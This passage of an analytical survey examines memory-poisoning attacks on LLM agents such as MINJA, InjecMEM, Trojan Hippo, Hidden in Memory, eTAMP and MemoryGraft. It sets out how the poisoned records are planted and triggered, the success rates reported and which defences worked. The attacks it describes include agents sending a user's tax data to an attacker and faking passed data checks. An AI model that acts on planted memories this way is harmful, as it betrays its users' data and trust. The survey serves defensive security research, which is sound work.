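Another unknown is whether a poisoned entry will survive until its trigger appears, which may take weeks. LightMem, as *ElasticMem* (2026) describes it, periodically compares old entries with new ones and deletes those that conflict. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that repeated consolidation can damage even accurate memories. GPT-5.4 solved 19 puzzles every time without a memory, but its accuracy fell sharply when it used notes that a model had repeatedly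 revised from correct solutions. A poisoned sentence could degrade in the same way, although a system with the rule in *Use and Disuse* might preserve it for as long as the store exists. Wang and colleagues leave open the question of whether a poisoned entry would last.

Some attacks also require knowledge of the model that writes the answer. MemPoison doesn't, because its payload is an ordinary sentence that any model can read. InjecMEM, by Tian and colleagues, has the opposite requirements. Its attacker needs no information about the embedder, but uses the internals of the answering model to optimise a short string of tokens. Tian and colleagues also recovered the format of the agent's final prompt beforehand and built practice prompts from it.

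A surrogate worked much less well for the answering model. A string optimised on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 steered that model in 78% of cases once the agent had retrieved the record, but never steered the 3-billion or 14-billion version. Optimising on the 1.5-billion and 7-billion versions together raised the rate to 37% on the 3-billion model and 64% on the 14-billion one. A string optimised jointly on Qwen and Mistral failed completely on Llama. An attacker who can't identify the model can join several strings, one per model. This worked 66% to 78% of the time on the three models the strings were made for. InjecMEM is also designed for memories that keep the original text, since rewriting would probably break up the string.

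An attacker who knows the exact record format may still gain little if the agent treats its memory with caution. *Membrane* (2026) tests this on a store of safety lessons that helps a guard model recognise harmful requests. One attacker could only give the system false feedback, while the other knew the format and wrote records directly into the store. With the second attacker, harmful requests got past the guard at most 2.5% of the time, compared with 2.1% for a clean memory. A separate check removed some of the retrieved records, and the guard treated the rest as background information that it did not have to follow. However, the poisoned records had no optimised trigger and were seldom retrieved, so a MemPoison-style record would be a harder test of the design.

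## Can the victim's ordinary words serve as the trigger?

An attacker doesn't have to get a trigger into the victim's query if the trigger is a term the victim will use anyway. The term might be a patient's number, a supplier's name or a subject such as back pain. The poisoned record stays in memory and takes effect when the victim asks an ordinary question about that patient, supplier or subject.

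In AgentPoison's formula, somebody adds the trigger $\tau$ to a request. With a natural trigger nobody adds anything. Write $Q_v$ for the ordinary requests that already contain the chosen term $v$. The attacker then wants to maximise

$$\Pr_{q\sim Q_v}\big[\mathrm{LLM}(q,\;R_K(q,D))=a_m\big]$$

The trigger's rate $p$ is the share of all requests that are in $Q_v$. The attacker no longer needs access at query time, but must predict what the victim will ask about. This may be easy for a hospital employee who knows which patients are on a ward, or for anyone who can look up a company's suppliers. The attacker still needs write access to a memory that the victim's agent searches, which is the harder requirement in the attacks published so far.

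### How MINJA plants a record by asking questions

Dong and colleagues designed MINJA to work without the privileges that AgentPoison and BadChain assume. Its attacker can only ask questions and read the answers, and can't edit the memory or insert triggers into other people's queries.

The attack uses a pair of terms. In the hospital example, the victim term is patient A's number and the target term is patient B's. The attacker wants the agent to answer questions about A with B's data, so that a clinician sees the wrong prescriptions. The attacker can't write that record, so the agent has to produce it, and an agent that gets a normal question about A has no reason to look up B. Dong and colleagues solve this in stages:

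1. The attacker asks an ordinary question about A and adds a note claiming that A's data is now filed under B.
2. The agent accepts the claim, repeats it at the start of its reasoning and fetches B's data. It then stores the question and the reasoning as a record.
3. The attacker asks again with a shorter note. The agent retrieves the earlier record, imitates it and stores another.
4. After four or five cuts the note is gone. The last record pairs an ordinary question about A with reasoning that leads to B.

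The repeated claim, which Dong and colleagues call a bridging step, gives the model a reason to switch patients when it later imitates the record. Removing the note makes the record's key more like the questions a victim would ask. The gradual shortening helps but is not essential. In a test on three pairs of drugs, the attack succeeded 88% of the time with it and 82% without it.

Some agents store a record only if the user confirms that the result was right. That check offers little protection here, because the attacker is the user giving the feedback.

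### What MINJA achieved

Dong and colleagues tested three agents. EHRAgent, which AgentPoison also attacked, worked with two hospital databases, MIMIC-III and eICU. RAP shopped on a simulated website, and the attacker wanted it to buy a different product. The third agent answered multiple-choice questions, and the attacker wanted it to shift its answer by four letters whenever a certain word appeared. Each row below averages nine pairs of terms.

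| Agent and model | Planting succeeded | Attack succeeded | Change in accuracy on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, patients (GPT-4) | 95.6% | 57.0% | −0.7 points |
| EHRAgent, drugs (GPT-4) | 98.5% | 90.0% | 0.0 points |
| Shopping (GPT-4) | 96.3% | 77.4% | −1.5 points |
| Shopping (GPT-4o) | 99.3% | 98.9% | −0.7 points |
| Multiple choice (GPT-4) | 100% | 68.9% | −10.0 points |
| Multiple choice (GPT-4o) | 100% | 68.9% | −10.0 points |

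The average success rate was 98.2% for planting and 76.8% for the attack. An attack counted as successful if the agent's response contained the malicious reasoning, whatever happened afterwards. The attack figure already accounts for failed planting, but it applies only when the trigger is present, because every test question contained the victim term. This condition matters much less than it did for AgentPoison, because people do ask about patients by number.

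Several features of the test favoured the attacker. The attacker's questions came unaltered from the same datasets as the questions the agents normally answer, so they probably resembled the victim's questions more closely than a stranger's guesses would. The attacker also submitted 15 questions in five or six versions each, for a total of 75 to 90 submissions, while ordinary users submitted only 50 questions. If the agent stored every version, the poisoned records outnumbered the benign ones. Ordinary users never asked about the victim term, so the memory held no correct record about patient A.

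As the number of ordinary questions rose from 25 to 100, adding benign records to the memory, the success rate of the attack on patients fell from 69% to 31%. The rate for the attack on drugs fell only from 96% to 89%, and the rate for the shopping attack barely changed. Dong and colleagues suggest that questions in the patient database are short and alike, which makes the poisoned records harder to retrieve. A question about A may differ from the same question about someone else only in the patient's number. An embedder may give the two questions nearly the same vector, so correct records about other patients may be retrieved instead of the poisoned ones.

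The attack also depends on a memory that keeps the agent's reasoning largely intact, as its low success rates on LangMem and Mem0 suggest.

Dong and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o could detect the queries that plant the backdoor. When told to look for claims that one patient's data is stored under another patient, it flagged 131 of 135 attack queries on the patient database but none on the shopping agent. When told to flag anything risky, it caught 53 of 135 attack queries on the shopping agent, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless queries on the patient database.

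### The attacker and the victim must share a memory

MINJA removes two assumptions about the attacker but still assumes that all users share a single memory. If each user had a separate memory, the attacker's questions would add records only to the attacker's own. Dong and colleagues argue that shared memory is common because an agent needs many examples from varied cases to work well. They also cite ChatGPT's setting "Improve the model for everyone", which they say lets users share their saved memories. That example is weak because letting a company improve its model with users' conversations doesn't put one user's records into another user's search results.

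Other work gives better reasons to take the assumption seriously. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) proposes an agent memory that shares reusable experience across users but keeps each user's preferences separate. That separation might not stop MINJA, because a record showing how to look up a patient resembles reusable experience.

*SAFE-Mem* (2026) compares isolating users' memories with checking who has authority over them. The attacker shared EHRAgent's memory with the victim, and the agent drafted code for the wrong patient on 72% of the victim's questions. None of that code ran, because a check refused any patient number that appeared only in entries another user had authority over. Without the check, 44% of the attacks succeeded. Isolating memories also stopped every attack, but it removed 71% of the memories that benign questions would otherwise have retrieved, compared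 with 2% for SAFE-Mem. A developer may therefore have good reason to keep memory shared and check ownership before the agent acts.

Ownership checks also work against a related problem, leaks between users. Lin and colleagues describe MemLeak, a study in which agents disclosed one user's entries to another because all users' records were in one pool. Partitioning the store, filtering by owner and checking the owner of retrieved entries could each block this.

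For systems with isolated memory, Dong and colleagues reply that an attacker could hijack the victim's account. A natural trigger would still work after the hijacker lost access. But MINJA's most worrying claim, that any user could attack any other, would no longer hold, because the attacker would have to break into each victim's account. That may be easier than gaining a developer's access, but it requires much more than being another user, and none of their experiments involved a hijacked account. The dozens of planting queries might also show up in the victim's chat history.

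### When memory already holds correct answers

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues re-examined MINJA on a health-record agent in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (January 2026). They thought the original tests were too favourable to the attacker because the agent's memory held too little at the start. They varied the initial memory and the number of attack queries and retrieved records. All the attacks used the same pair of patients and the same question, about the length of a stay in intensive care, but the researchers repeated them with 50 versions of the misleading note.

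| Memory before the attack | Attack queries | Records retrieved, at most | Success, GPT-4o-mini | Success, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 2 | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six benign records | 2 or 4 | 3 | 6–7% | 0% |
| Six benign records | 4 | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six benign records | 4 | 10 | 38% | 27% |

Six records were enough to defeat the attack almost completely. Four were general health queries, and two were correct answers to different questions about the victim patient. Dong and colleagues had left out records of the second kind.

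A natural trigger is a word that other people also use, and each correct answer they get adds a record to memory that competes with the poisoned ones. An attack with a natural trigger should therefore work best on a patient or supplier that nobody has asked about yet. Artificial triggers don't share this weakness. AgentPoison's optimised trigger, for example, leaves the poisoned records with almost no competition.

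Retrieving more records helped the attacker. The memory held ten records, four poisoned and six benign, so at the setting in the last row GPT-4o-mini presumably saw all of them. It still did what the attacker wanted only 38% of the time. The remaining obstacle at that point was the model's choice between conflicting examples, not retrieval.

Sunil and colleagues conclude that MINJA is much less effective in realistic conditions, but they tested a much weaker attack. Their attacker submitted two or four queries, compared with MINJA's 75 or more, and every query included some version of the note. MINJA's attacker also submits and stores the plain question, which Sunil and colleagues used only as the test question. Their agent also retrieved records by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. Adding a long note to a question puts it far from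 the original by this measure, even though an embedder might place the two close together. The results show that a few correct records can defeat a small attack, but not whether they would defeat a full-sized one.

Sunil and colleagues also expect hospitals with millions of records to be even safer, but that depends on what the records are about. In the tests by Dong and colleagues, adding records that didn't mention the victim term weakened the attack on patients but had little effect on the other two.

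The two papers' injection rates aren't comparable either. For GPT-4o-mini, Sunil and colleagues' rate fell from 100% to about 27% when memory held benign records, then rose back to 100% as the agent retrieved more records. The number of records retrieved later wouldn't change how often planting succeeds, so this rate seems to measure retrieval rather than planting.

Sunil and colleagues then gave each candidate record a trust score and stored only those with high scores. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the filter rejected all 23 candidates, including the benign ones. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates, all with perfect scores, and 54 of the 82 were poisoned.

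### A whole topic as the trigger

InjecMEM uses a topic such as health or finance as its trigger, and the attacker needs only one interaction with the agent. Tian and colleagues contrast this with MINJA, which needs many interactions and is tied to one term.

The attacker's single message has two parts. The first, called the anchor, names the topic and lists words people often use when discussing it. For health, these include common symptoms and treatments. The list is broad so that the record sits near the centre of the topic, close to many different questions. The second part is the optimised string described earlier, which steers the answering model.

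Tian and colleagues planted one record per topic in MemoryOS, then asked questions about that topic while unrelated conversations kept filling the memory. They compared the anchor with an ordinary paragraph about the same topic. The rates below are averages over 19 topics.

| Questions counted | Retrieved with the anchor | Retrieved with an ordinary paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| First question on the topic | 61% | 58% |
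| First 10 questions | 43% | 25% |
| First 50 questions | 35% | 9% |

The anchor makes little difference at first, but it keeps the poisoned record retrievable for much longer. Retrieval probably declines because each question about the topic adds another record that competes with the poisoned one, which is similar to the problem MINJA has with correct records.

InjecMEM's overall retrieval rate of 46.5% is the plain average of the anchor's three rates. Of those retrievals, 76.6% produced the attacker's output, giving an end-to-end success rate of 35.6%. If that share is the same throughout, the attack succeeds on about 47% of first questions but only 27% of the first 50. On MemGPT, a second memory system, the end-to-end rate was 18%, partly because the researchers reused the string they had optimised for MemoryOS.

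A language model generated most of the conversations and questions in these tests, so Tian and colleagues repeated the test with conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT. The attack succeeded on 46% of first questions about health and 41% of those about finance, close to what the main results would predict. However, they used only WildChat conversations unrelated to the target topic, so memory held no real users' records about that topic, which are the records most likely to compete with the poisoned one.

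Three detectors that screened retrieved records reduced the end-to-end rate from 36% to between 27% and 30%. A perplexity filter set to stop the attack completely also blocked 72% of benign records.

#### Whose memory does InjecMEM reach?

Tian and colleagues describe an attacker sending a message, the memory storing it, and "benign users" later asking about the topic. They don't say that these users share a memory store with the attacker. MemoryOS keeps a profile of the user's personality and needs, which suggests that each memory serves one person.

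InjecMEM therefore needs the same shared memory as MINJA, or a way into the victim's own memory. Tian and colleagues suggest reaching the victim's memory through a compromised tool that returns an email containing the poisoned text. The attacker would then need to control something the victim's agent reads instead of having an account. The success rates they report apply only once the record is in the right memory, so they don't measure how likely an attacker is to get it there.

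### How often will the victim say it?

Suppose that an agent handles 200 queries a day and that one query in 1,000 mentions the attacker's term. All the numbers in this example are invented. In 30 days the agent handles 6,000 queries, so the term should appear about six times. If the queries are independent, the chance that it appears at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^n=1-0.999^{6000}\approx 99.8\%$$

The table shows the same calculation for other terms. The last column uses the earlier invented rates of 0.8 for retrieval and 0.6 for action, and applies only when the record is already in memory.

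| Share of queries with the term | Expected appearances in 30 days | Chance of at least one | Expected harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 300 | almost 100% | 144 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6 | 99.8% | 2.9 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6 | 45% | 0.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.06 | 6% | 0.03 |
| Artificial string nobody types | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Even a fairly rare term is likely to appear within a month, but an artificial string may never appear unless the attacker delivers it.

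Real queries aren't independent, which somewhat reduces the attacker's chances. Staff may ask about a patient six times in one day and never again. If mentions always come in groups of six, the agent should see about one group a month, and the chance of seeing at least one in a given month falls to about 63%. The attacker can compensate by choosing a patient who is about to be admitted, which again requires knowledge of the victim but not access to the query.

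The chance that the trigger appears also depends on how many people use the memory. A single user who sends 20 queries a day sends only 600 a month. If one in 1,000 queries contains the trigger, the chance that it appears at least once in that month is 45%. Shared memory lets the attacker plant the record and also exposes it to more people's queries.

### Common words are harder to control

A more common term activates the record more often but makes the attack less precise. Backdoors trained into a model's weights show the same trade-off. *BadNL* (2020) reports that frequent trigger words are harder to detect but make the model misclassify clean texts that happen to contain them. In *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (2026), short and uncommon triggers stayed separate from clean requests, while one very common English word set off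 the backdoor on requests meant to be clean.

Longer triggers activate the backdoor by accident less often. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tested 5,000 general queries and found that about 1% activated the backdoor when the trigger was one word, and 0.3% or fewer when it was two or more. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) requires a trigger word that people seldom use, and chooses it by comparing how often candidate words appear in three chat datasets, including WildChat.

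Attackers who have another way to deliver the trigger don't want users to say it unprompted, whereas an attacker with a natural trigger is targeting the users who do. Both could use the same word counts from chat datasets, but they would look for different words. The comparison with trained backdoors is limited, because a memory backdoor can also misfire on a similar query that doesn't contain the trigger term.

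MINJA's multiple-choice agent retrieved poisoned records even for questions without the victim word. On average, only about 3.2 of the five records retrieved for those questions were benign, so nearly two were poisoned. Accuracy on those questions fell by 10 points, compared with less than 2 for the other agents. When the agent retrieved eight records instead of five, the loss shrank to about 4 points, probably because more benign examples reached the model. These losses are rough estimates because there were only ten test questions per pair of terms. MINJA did far more damage to the personal assistant in the MemPoison tests.

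People are also more likely to notice a backdoor that activates often. In the invented example, a trigger term that appears in one query out of 20 would cause nearly five harmful actions a day. Someone would probably complain within the week, and the operator might then find the record. A term that appears in one query out of 1,000 would cause about three a month, and each could pass for an ordinary mistake. How much this matters depends on the harm. An attacker who wants an assistant to favour one brand may prefer a common topic, because each biased answer is hard to recognise as an attack. An attacker who wants one patient's prescriptions mixed up needs only a few activations, and would do better to use that patient's number as the trigger.

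## Can one piece of outside content plant an attack that waits for a topic?

In experiments, a single email or document has planted a record that did nothing until the user raised a certain topic. The attacker never used the victim's agent or altered a query. MINJA's attacker also needs no access at query time, but must be a user who shares the victim's memory. An attacker who works through outside content needs the victim's agent to read something the attacker wrote, but doesn't need shared memory.

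### An email that waits for a conversation about tax

In *Trojan Hippo*, Piet, Das and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of attack on a simulated email assistant. The attacker sends the user an email containing hidden instructions. When the user asks the assistant to read the inbox, the instructions get into its long-term memory. Many conversations later, the user asks for help with a tax return and mentions their income, and the assistant emails that message to the attacker.

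In this scenario, the user and the developer are honest. The attacker controls the sender name, subject and body of an incoming email, but can't impersonate the user or alter mail from the user's real contacts. The attacker also can't change the agent's code, its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), its memory software or the user's requests, and can't read or edit the memory store. The attacker therefore can't tell whether the agent has stored the instructions until the stolen data arrives.

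Piet and colleagues assume a better-informed attacker, who has full knowledge of the system prompt, the memory design and the tools, but not of the model's weights. They justify this as an upper bound, because a defence that stops a well-informed attacker should also stop one who knows less. They add that an attacker can learn a lot about a public product by building and probing a similar agent.

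A program wrote attack emails, tried them on a training copy of the agent and used the failures to improve them. It did this separately for each memory design, defence and topic (finance, health, legal matters, tax and identity documents). The researchers then tested the best email on four new conversations per topic, with different wording and names.

Trojan Hippo also explains why an attacker might use memory instead of a direct instruction. An attacker whose email reaches the agent could tell it to forward the inbox, but the agent can only send data it can already access. The user's income or diagnosis may not be anywhere in the system until the user mentions it in a later conversation, so an attack meant to steal that information has to wait until then.

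### What the topic does in four memory designs

Piet and colleagues tested four ways of storing and recalling the past:

- In the explicit list, the agent saves notes about the user with a memory tool, and the whole list goes into the system prompt at every turn.
- Mem0 extracts facts from each conversation and retrieves the ten closest to the user's current message.
- RAG (retrieval-augmented generation) cuts past conversations into chunks of 512 characters and retrieves the eight closest to the current message.
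- The full-history design keeps all past conversations in the context window and drops the oldest text when the window is full.

With Mem0 and RAG, the system has to retrieve the poisoned record in response to the user's message about tax, and the model then has to recognise that the message matches the occasion described in the record. With the explicit list and the full history, the record is already in the context, so the topic affects only whether the model acts on it.

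The table shows how often the attack succeeded with no defence, after 100 ordinary conversations. For GPT-5, the researchers reused the emails they had optimised for GPT-5-mini.

| Memory design | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 (reused emails) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Explicit list | 85% | 15% | 5% |
| Mem0 | 80% | 85% | 0% |
| RAG | 85% | 80% | 70% |
| Full history | 100% | 60% | 35% |

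Each design has 20 tests, four conversations for each of five topics, so one test counts for five percentage points. The single success against Gemini without memory may have happened because the assistant opened the malicious email again.

The GPT-5 results suggest that the attacker's knowledge matters more for some memory designs than for others. The reused emails still worked well with RAG, which stores the text of conversations, but failed completely with Mem0, which rewrites it. Piet and colleagues expect emails optimised for GPT-5 to do better, but they didn't test this because of the cost.

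All these rates apply only when the agent has read the email and the user has raised the topic. The test users also disclosed a lot of information worth stealing. One user's message, for example, includes a driving licence number and the last digits of a social security number.

### Does the record survive 100 conversations?

For Gemini, the success rate was high when the sensitive topic came up right after the planting, and it stayed high after as many as 100 ordinary conversations. It fluctuated but showed no steady decline.

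To find out why the attack's success varied, Piet and colleagues shuffled the 100 conversations into 20 different orders. With the full history, the attack succeeded in every test for 14 of the orders and much less often for the other six. The standard deviation was 33 percentage points for the full history and 43 for RAG. The table doesn't show this variation because it gives a single figure for each design. The attack can therefore last, but its success depends heavily on the order of the user's other conversations, which the attacker cannot control.

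The full-history design also limits how long the attack can last. Once newer conversations fill the context window, the agent drops the oldest text, including the attacker's instructions. A hundred conversations were apparently too few to fill Gemini's context window.

### Four defences and what they cost

Piet and colleagues tested a defence at each of three steps: storing the record, retrieving it and sending the data.

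- *User messages only* stores what the user writes and discards the assistant's replies and the tools' output.
- *No writing after untrusted content* stops all writing to memory for the rest of a session once the agent has read the inbox.
- *Short records* limits each stored item to 80 characters, so that the condition and the harmful instruction are less likely to fit in one record.
- *Information-flow control* tracks whether a session has come into contact with untrusted content and, if it has, blocks the tools that send email.

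The results below are for Gemini after 100 ordinary conversations. Each cell gives the attack's success rate, followed by the agent's average score on seven kinds of legitimate task.

| Defence | Explicit list | Mem0 | RAG | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% / 74% | 80% / 94% | 85% / 99% | 100% / 86% |
| User messages only | not applicable | 10% / 76% | 5% / 89% | 5% / 75% |
| No writing after untrusted content | 0% / 54% | 5% / 66% | 5% / 71% | 0% / 57% |
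| Short records | 85% / 59% | 20% / 79% | 30% / 89% | not applicable |
| Information-flow control | 0% / 51% | 0% / 65% | 0% / 71% | 0% / 57% |

Most results with a defence in place are between 0% and 5%, but the length limit did nothing to protect Gemini's explicit list, because an attacker can write an instruction short enough to fit. On GPT-5-mini, every defence reduced the rate to zero except the length limit with RAG, which left it at 15%.

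The average score doesn't show which kinds of task stop working altogether. If memory stores only user messages, the assistant forgets its own suggestions, such as a study plan it drew up last week. On RAG, Gemini's score for recalling them fell from 95% to 25%. If the agent can't write to memory after reading the inbox, it remembers nothing the user tells it in the rest of that session. Information-flow control prevents the assistant from replying to an email it has just read, which is a large part of an email assistant's job.

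Information-flow control is the only one of the four with a proof behind it. It has four rules:

1. A session becomes tainted when the agent reads the inbox or retrieves a tainted record.
2. A tainted session stays tainted until it ends.
3. Any record that the agent writes in a tainted session is tainted.
4. The software blocks every sending tool in a tainted session.

This policy blocks Trojan Hippo. The agent reads the malicious email before storing its instructions, so the stored record is tainted under the first three rules. To steal anything, the agent has to retrieve that record in the later session, which taints that session too. The fourth rule allows sending only in an untainted session, so the agent can't send the data.

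The proof holds whatever the model does and however well the attacker writes the email, but it depends on the developer listing every tool that reads untrusted content and every tool that can send data out. It also covers only sending data out, so it would not stop a poisoned record from making the assistant give the user bad tax advice.

### A document that plants a false memory

*Hidden in Memory* tests this broader kind of harm. The attacker hides text in a document, web page or code repository to make the assistant save a false fact about the user, such as that the user prefers a certain brand or always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address. The assistant then acts on the false fact when it seems relevant.

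This attacker knows less than Trojan Hippo's and has no access to the system prompt, the memory mechanism or the memory's contents. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) assumes an even more limited attacker, who can't query the victim's agent or see its outputs and can only publish content and wait.

To write the hidden text, the researchers had one language model propose a template and another criticise the failures. The result is a single template that works with many documents and many false facts. They could also reword the false fact so that users' requests were more likely to retrieve it. If $m$ is the original wording, $C(m)$ the set of rewordings with the same meaning, and $Q$ a set of requests the attacker expects, the best rewording is

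$$\tilde m=\arg\max_{m'\in C(m)}\;\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\mathrm{sim}(q,m')$$

AgentPoison adds a phrase to the request to bring it closer to the poisoned record. This method instead brings the record closer to requests that users are likely to make anyway, so nobody has to add a phrase to them.

#### The three stages

*Hidden in Memory* measures writing, retrieval and use separately. The table covers false memories meant to change an agent's actions, in tests where the assistant's own model decides what to save. A related request is one on the same subject as the false memory.

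| Model | Written | Retrieved for a related request | Acted on, once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 89% | 95% | 80% |

The paper's best-known figure, that 99.8% of false memories were written on GPT-5.5, comes from different tests, which used memories meant to change what the assistant says. When a separate program managed the memory, GPT-5.5's rate was 75% for those memories and 47% for memories meant to change what the assistant does.

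The last column gives the other headline figure, a range of 60% to 89%. The ICML 2026 abstract of *Hidden in Memory* describes it as the share of evaluations with intended actions "among successful injections". The full paper defines it more narrowly, as the share of later sessions affected once the false memory is in the model's context. Both definitions leave out attempts in which the assistant never saved the memory, so neither gives an end-to-end rate, as Lin and colleagues also point out.

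Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows how much this matters. It acted on 60% of the false memories it was given, but it seldom saved one in the first place:

$$0.065\times 0.94\times 0.60\approx 3.7\%$$

The researchers separated the stages partly because this model produced only 15 successful injections of this kind, too few to study what happened next.

They also report end-to-end rates, with a separate model choosing which memories to retrieve. For related requests, the rates were 3% to 66% for actions and 41% to 74% for conversation. For unrelated requests, they were at most 5% for actions and 1% for conversation. Even these rates apply only when the user has given the assistant the malicious document.

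#### Real products and prompt-based defences

The researchers tried some of their successful attacks by hand on the real web interfaces. The false memory got into ChatGPT and Claude in 24 of 25 attempts each, and into Kimi in 22 of 25. This is good evidence that the attack can work on deployed products, but weak evidence of how often it would, because the researchers had chosen attacks that already worked.

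How the developer presents documents and memory tools to the model also affects how many false memories it saves. GPT-5.5 saved nearly every false memory with a setup like ChatGPT's, but fewer with setups modelled on Claude's and Gemini's.

Instructions not to save memories from outside content helped unevenly. One optimised set of instructions cut the rate at which Kimi saved planted memories about conversation to 6%, but the rate rose to 65% when the attacker adapted the hidden text to that defence. The rate stayed at zero on Claude and Gemini.

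### A web page that affects a task on another site

*Poison Once, Exploit Forever* (Zou, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes eTAMP, an attack on web-browsing agents that keep a full record of past tasks. The attacker can post only what ordinary users can. The agent sees this content during one task, perhaps on a product page, and saves it with everything else from that task. Later, during a different task on a different website, the agent follows the saved instructions.

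A common safeguard is to let an agent act only on the site it needs for its current task, so that a malicious product page can't make it post on the user's forum account. eTAMP gets around this because the instructions arrive while the agent has access to the shop and take effect later, when it has legitimate access to the forum.

The attack's highest success rates were 32.5% against GPT-5-mini, 23.4% against GPT-5.2 and 19.5% against GPT-OSS-120B. The rate rose as much as eightfold when the researchers made the websites unreliable by dropping clicks or garbling text. GPT-5.2 was still vulnerable, even though it was better than the other models at completing tasks.

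These rates assume that the agent has stored the record of the first task and can find it during the second. Zou and colleagues inserted the record into the conversation before the second task began, to simulate retrieval from memory. In a system that searches by similarity, a record of shopping for a printer would probably score poorly against a request to post on a forum. The test is closer to an agent that keeps its recent tasks in context. Zou and colleagues also tested only unedited records, and they leave open whether summarizing a record would remove the malicious text.

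### Bad advice disguised as past success

*MemoryGraft* poisons the agent's memory of how to do its work. The attacker puts false examples of past success in a document such as a software project's README. The examples recommend unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping a data check and marking it as passed. When the agent later gets a similar task, it retrieves the examples and may imitate them.

The test used GPT-4o in DataInterpreter, a data-analysis agent from the MetaGPT framework. The document contained code that built a memory store with 100 benign records and 10 poisoned ones. For each of 12 ordinary requests, the agent then searched this store using both word overlap and vector similarity. A poisoned record needed to rank in the top three on only one measure to be retrieved. Of the 48 records retrieved, 23 (48%) were poisoned, although poisoned records made up only 9% of the store.

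This result covers only retrieval. *MemoryGraft* claims that the agent then adopts the unsafe shortcuts, but gives no figure for how often this happened. The 12 requests were also written by hand, and the attacker's code wrote every record in the test store, including the benign ones. In a real agent with thousands of its own records, the poisoned ones would face more competition for retrieval.

A more serious limitation is that the agent must run code from the document. An attacker whose code runs on the victim's machine may be able to steal data or install malware without waiting for the agent to imitate a bad example. The memory attack makes most sense if the code runs in a restricted environment that can write to memory but do little else.

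*MemoryGraft* proposes that the agent sign a record of each task it completes and ignore any record without a valid signature. That should stop records written by the attacker's code, but probably not eTAMP. In eTAMP, the agent does complete the first task, so its record of that task would have a valid signature even though it contains the malicious text.

### Is an attack that activates on any similar task still triggered?

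The difference between *MemoryGraft* and MINJA is how many requests activate the attack. MINJA's record applies to one patient, while *MemoryGraft*'s applies to data cleaning in general. *MemoryGraft* describes its attack as trigger-free because nobody has to insert a special phrase into the request, and it says MINJA relies on explicit triggers. But MINJA's victim doesn't insert a special phrase either and only asks about a patient.

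The word "trigger-free" combines two separate questions: whether somebody has to supply something that the user wouldn't have supplied anyway, and whether the harm depends on the request. For the second question, let $h(q)$ be the chance of harm when the user makes request $q$ and the poisoned record is in memory. The attack has a trigger if $h(q)$ is high for some requests and close to zero for the rest, even if users supply the trigger themselves, and it has none if $h(q)$ is about the same for every request.

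| Attack | What activates it | Does the attacker have to supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | An optimised phrase in the request | Yes, in practice |
| MemVenom | A visual pattern on a web page | Yes |
| Trojan Hippo | A sensitive topic | No |
| *Hidden in Memory* | A request related to the false memory | No |
| eTAMP | A later task on another site | No |
| *MemoryGraft* | A task similar to a poisoned example | No |

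MemVenom, by Zhang and colleagues, is triggered on both counts. *Hidden in Memory* needs nothing from the attacker at query time, but it clearly has a trigger, because its success rate falls to 5% or less when the request is unrelated. *MemoryGraft* is harder to classify. Its poisoned records turned up for several kinds of data work, so it is best described as having a very broad natural trigger, which may be almost anything the agent is normally asked to do. The test included no unrelated tasks, so it doesn't show where the trigger ends.

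Some designs allow an attack with no trigger. According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), the Hermes agent copies its stored memory into the system prompt at the start of every session. A record in that memory telling the agent to do something in every conversation would not depend on any topic. OpenClaw, another open-source agent, reads its memory only when the model runs a search, so the same record would affect only some sessions.

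Either way, the attacker has no access at query time. The distinction matters more for avoiding detection, because a broad trigger causes harm more often and gives the user more chances to notice. Trojan Hippo's choice of topic keeps the attack quiet until there is something worth stealing. However, its success rate covers only the session with the sensitive topic, so it doesn't show whether the agent sent the attacker harmless messages before then.

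### What still has to go right for the attacker

An attacker who relies on outside content needs the agent to read it, which adds an event, $E$, to the earlier chain of conditions:

$$P(\text{harm})=P(E)\,P(W\mid E)\,P(T\mid E,W)\,P(R\mid E,W,T)\,P(A\mid E,W,T,R)$$

Email is the easiest way to get an agent to read the attacker's content. Piet and colleagues gave their assistant a tool that opens the whole inbox, so $P(E)$ could be close to 1 for a user who often asks for a summary of new mail. An agent that searches for particular emails might never open the attacker's, and an agent reads a web page only if it visits that page.

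The agent then has to store the content. This step was the main obstacle to attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in *Hidden in Memory*, and Piet and colleagues placed two of their defences here. Finally, the agent has to retrieve the record when the topic comes up, unless it keeps every memory in context.

Finally, the agent must be able to do the harm. Trojan Hippo requires a tool that can send data to the attacker, and *MemoryGraft*'s shortcuts require an agent that runs code. A false memory about a favourite brand needs no tool, because the recommendation is the harm.

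With several conditions to meet, the chance for any one victim may be low. Suppose that the agent reads one in five of the attacker's emails and that half of the users later discuss tax while the record is still in memory. With Trojan Hippo's 85% for Gemini and RAG, the attack succeeds against

$$0.2\times 0.5\times 0.85=8.5\%$$

of users. The first two numbers are invented. But email is cheap, and an attacker who sent the same message to 10,000 people with this setup would get data from about 850 of them. An attacker who has to break into each account can't do this nearly as easily.

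### Is this more realistic than writing to memory directly?

Piet and colleagues leave out malicious users and attackers who edit the memory directly, because they consider both less realistic. Zou and colleagues call MINJA's shared memory unrealistic, arguing that users typically have their own.

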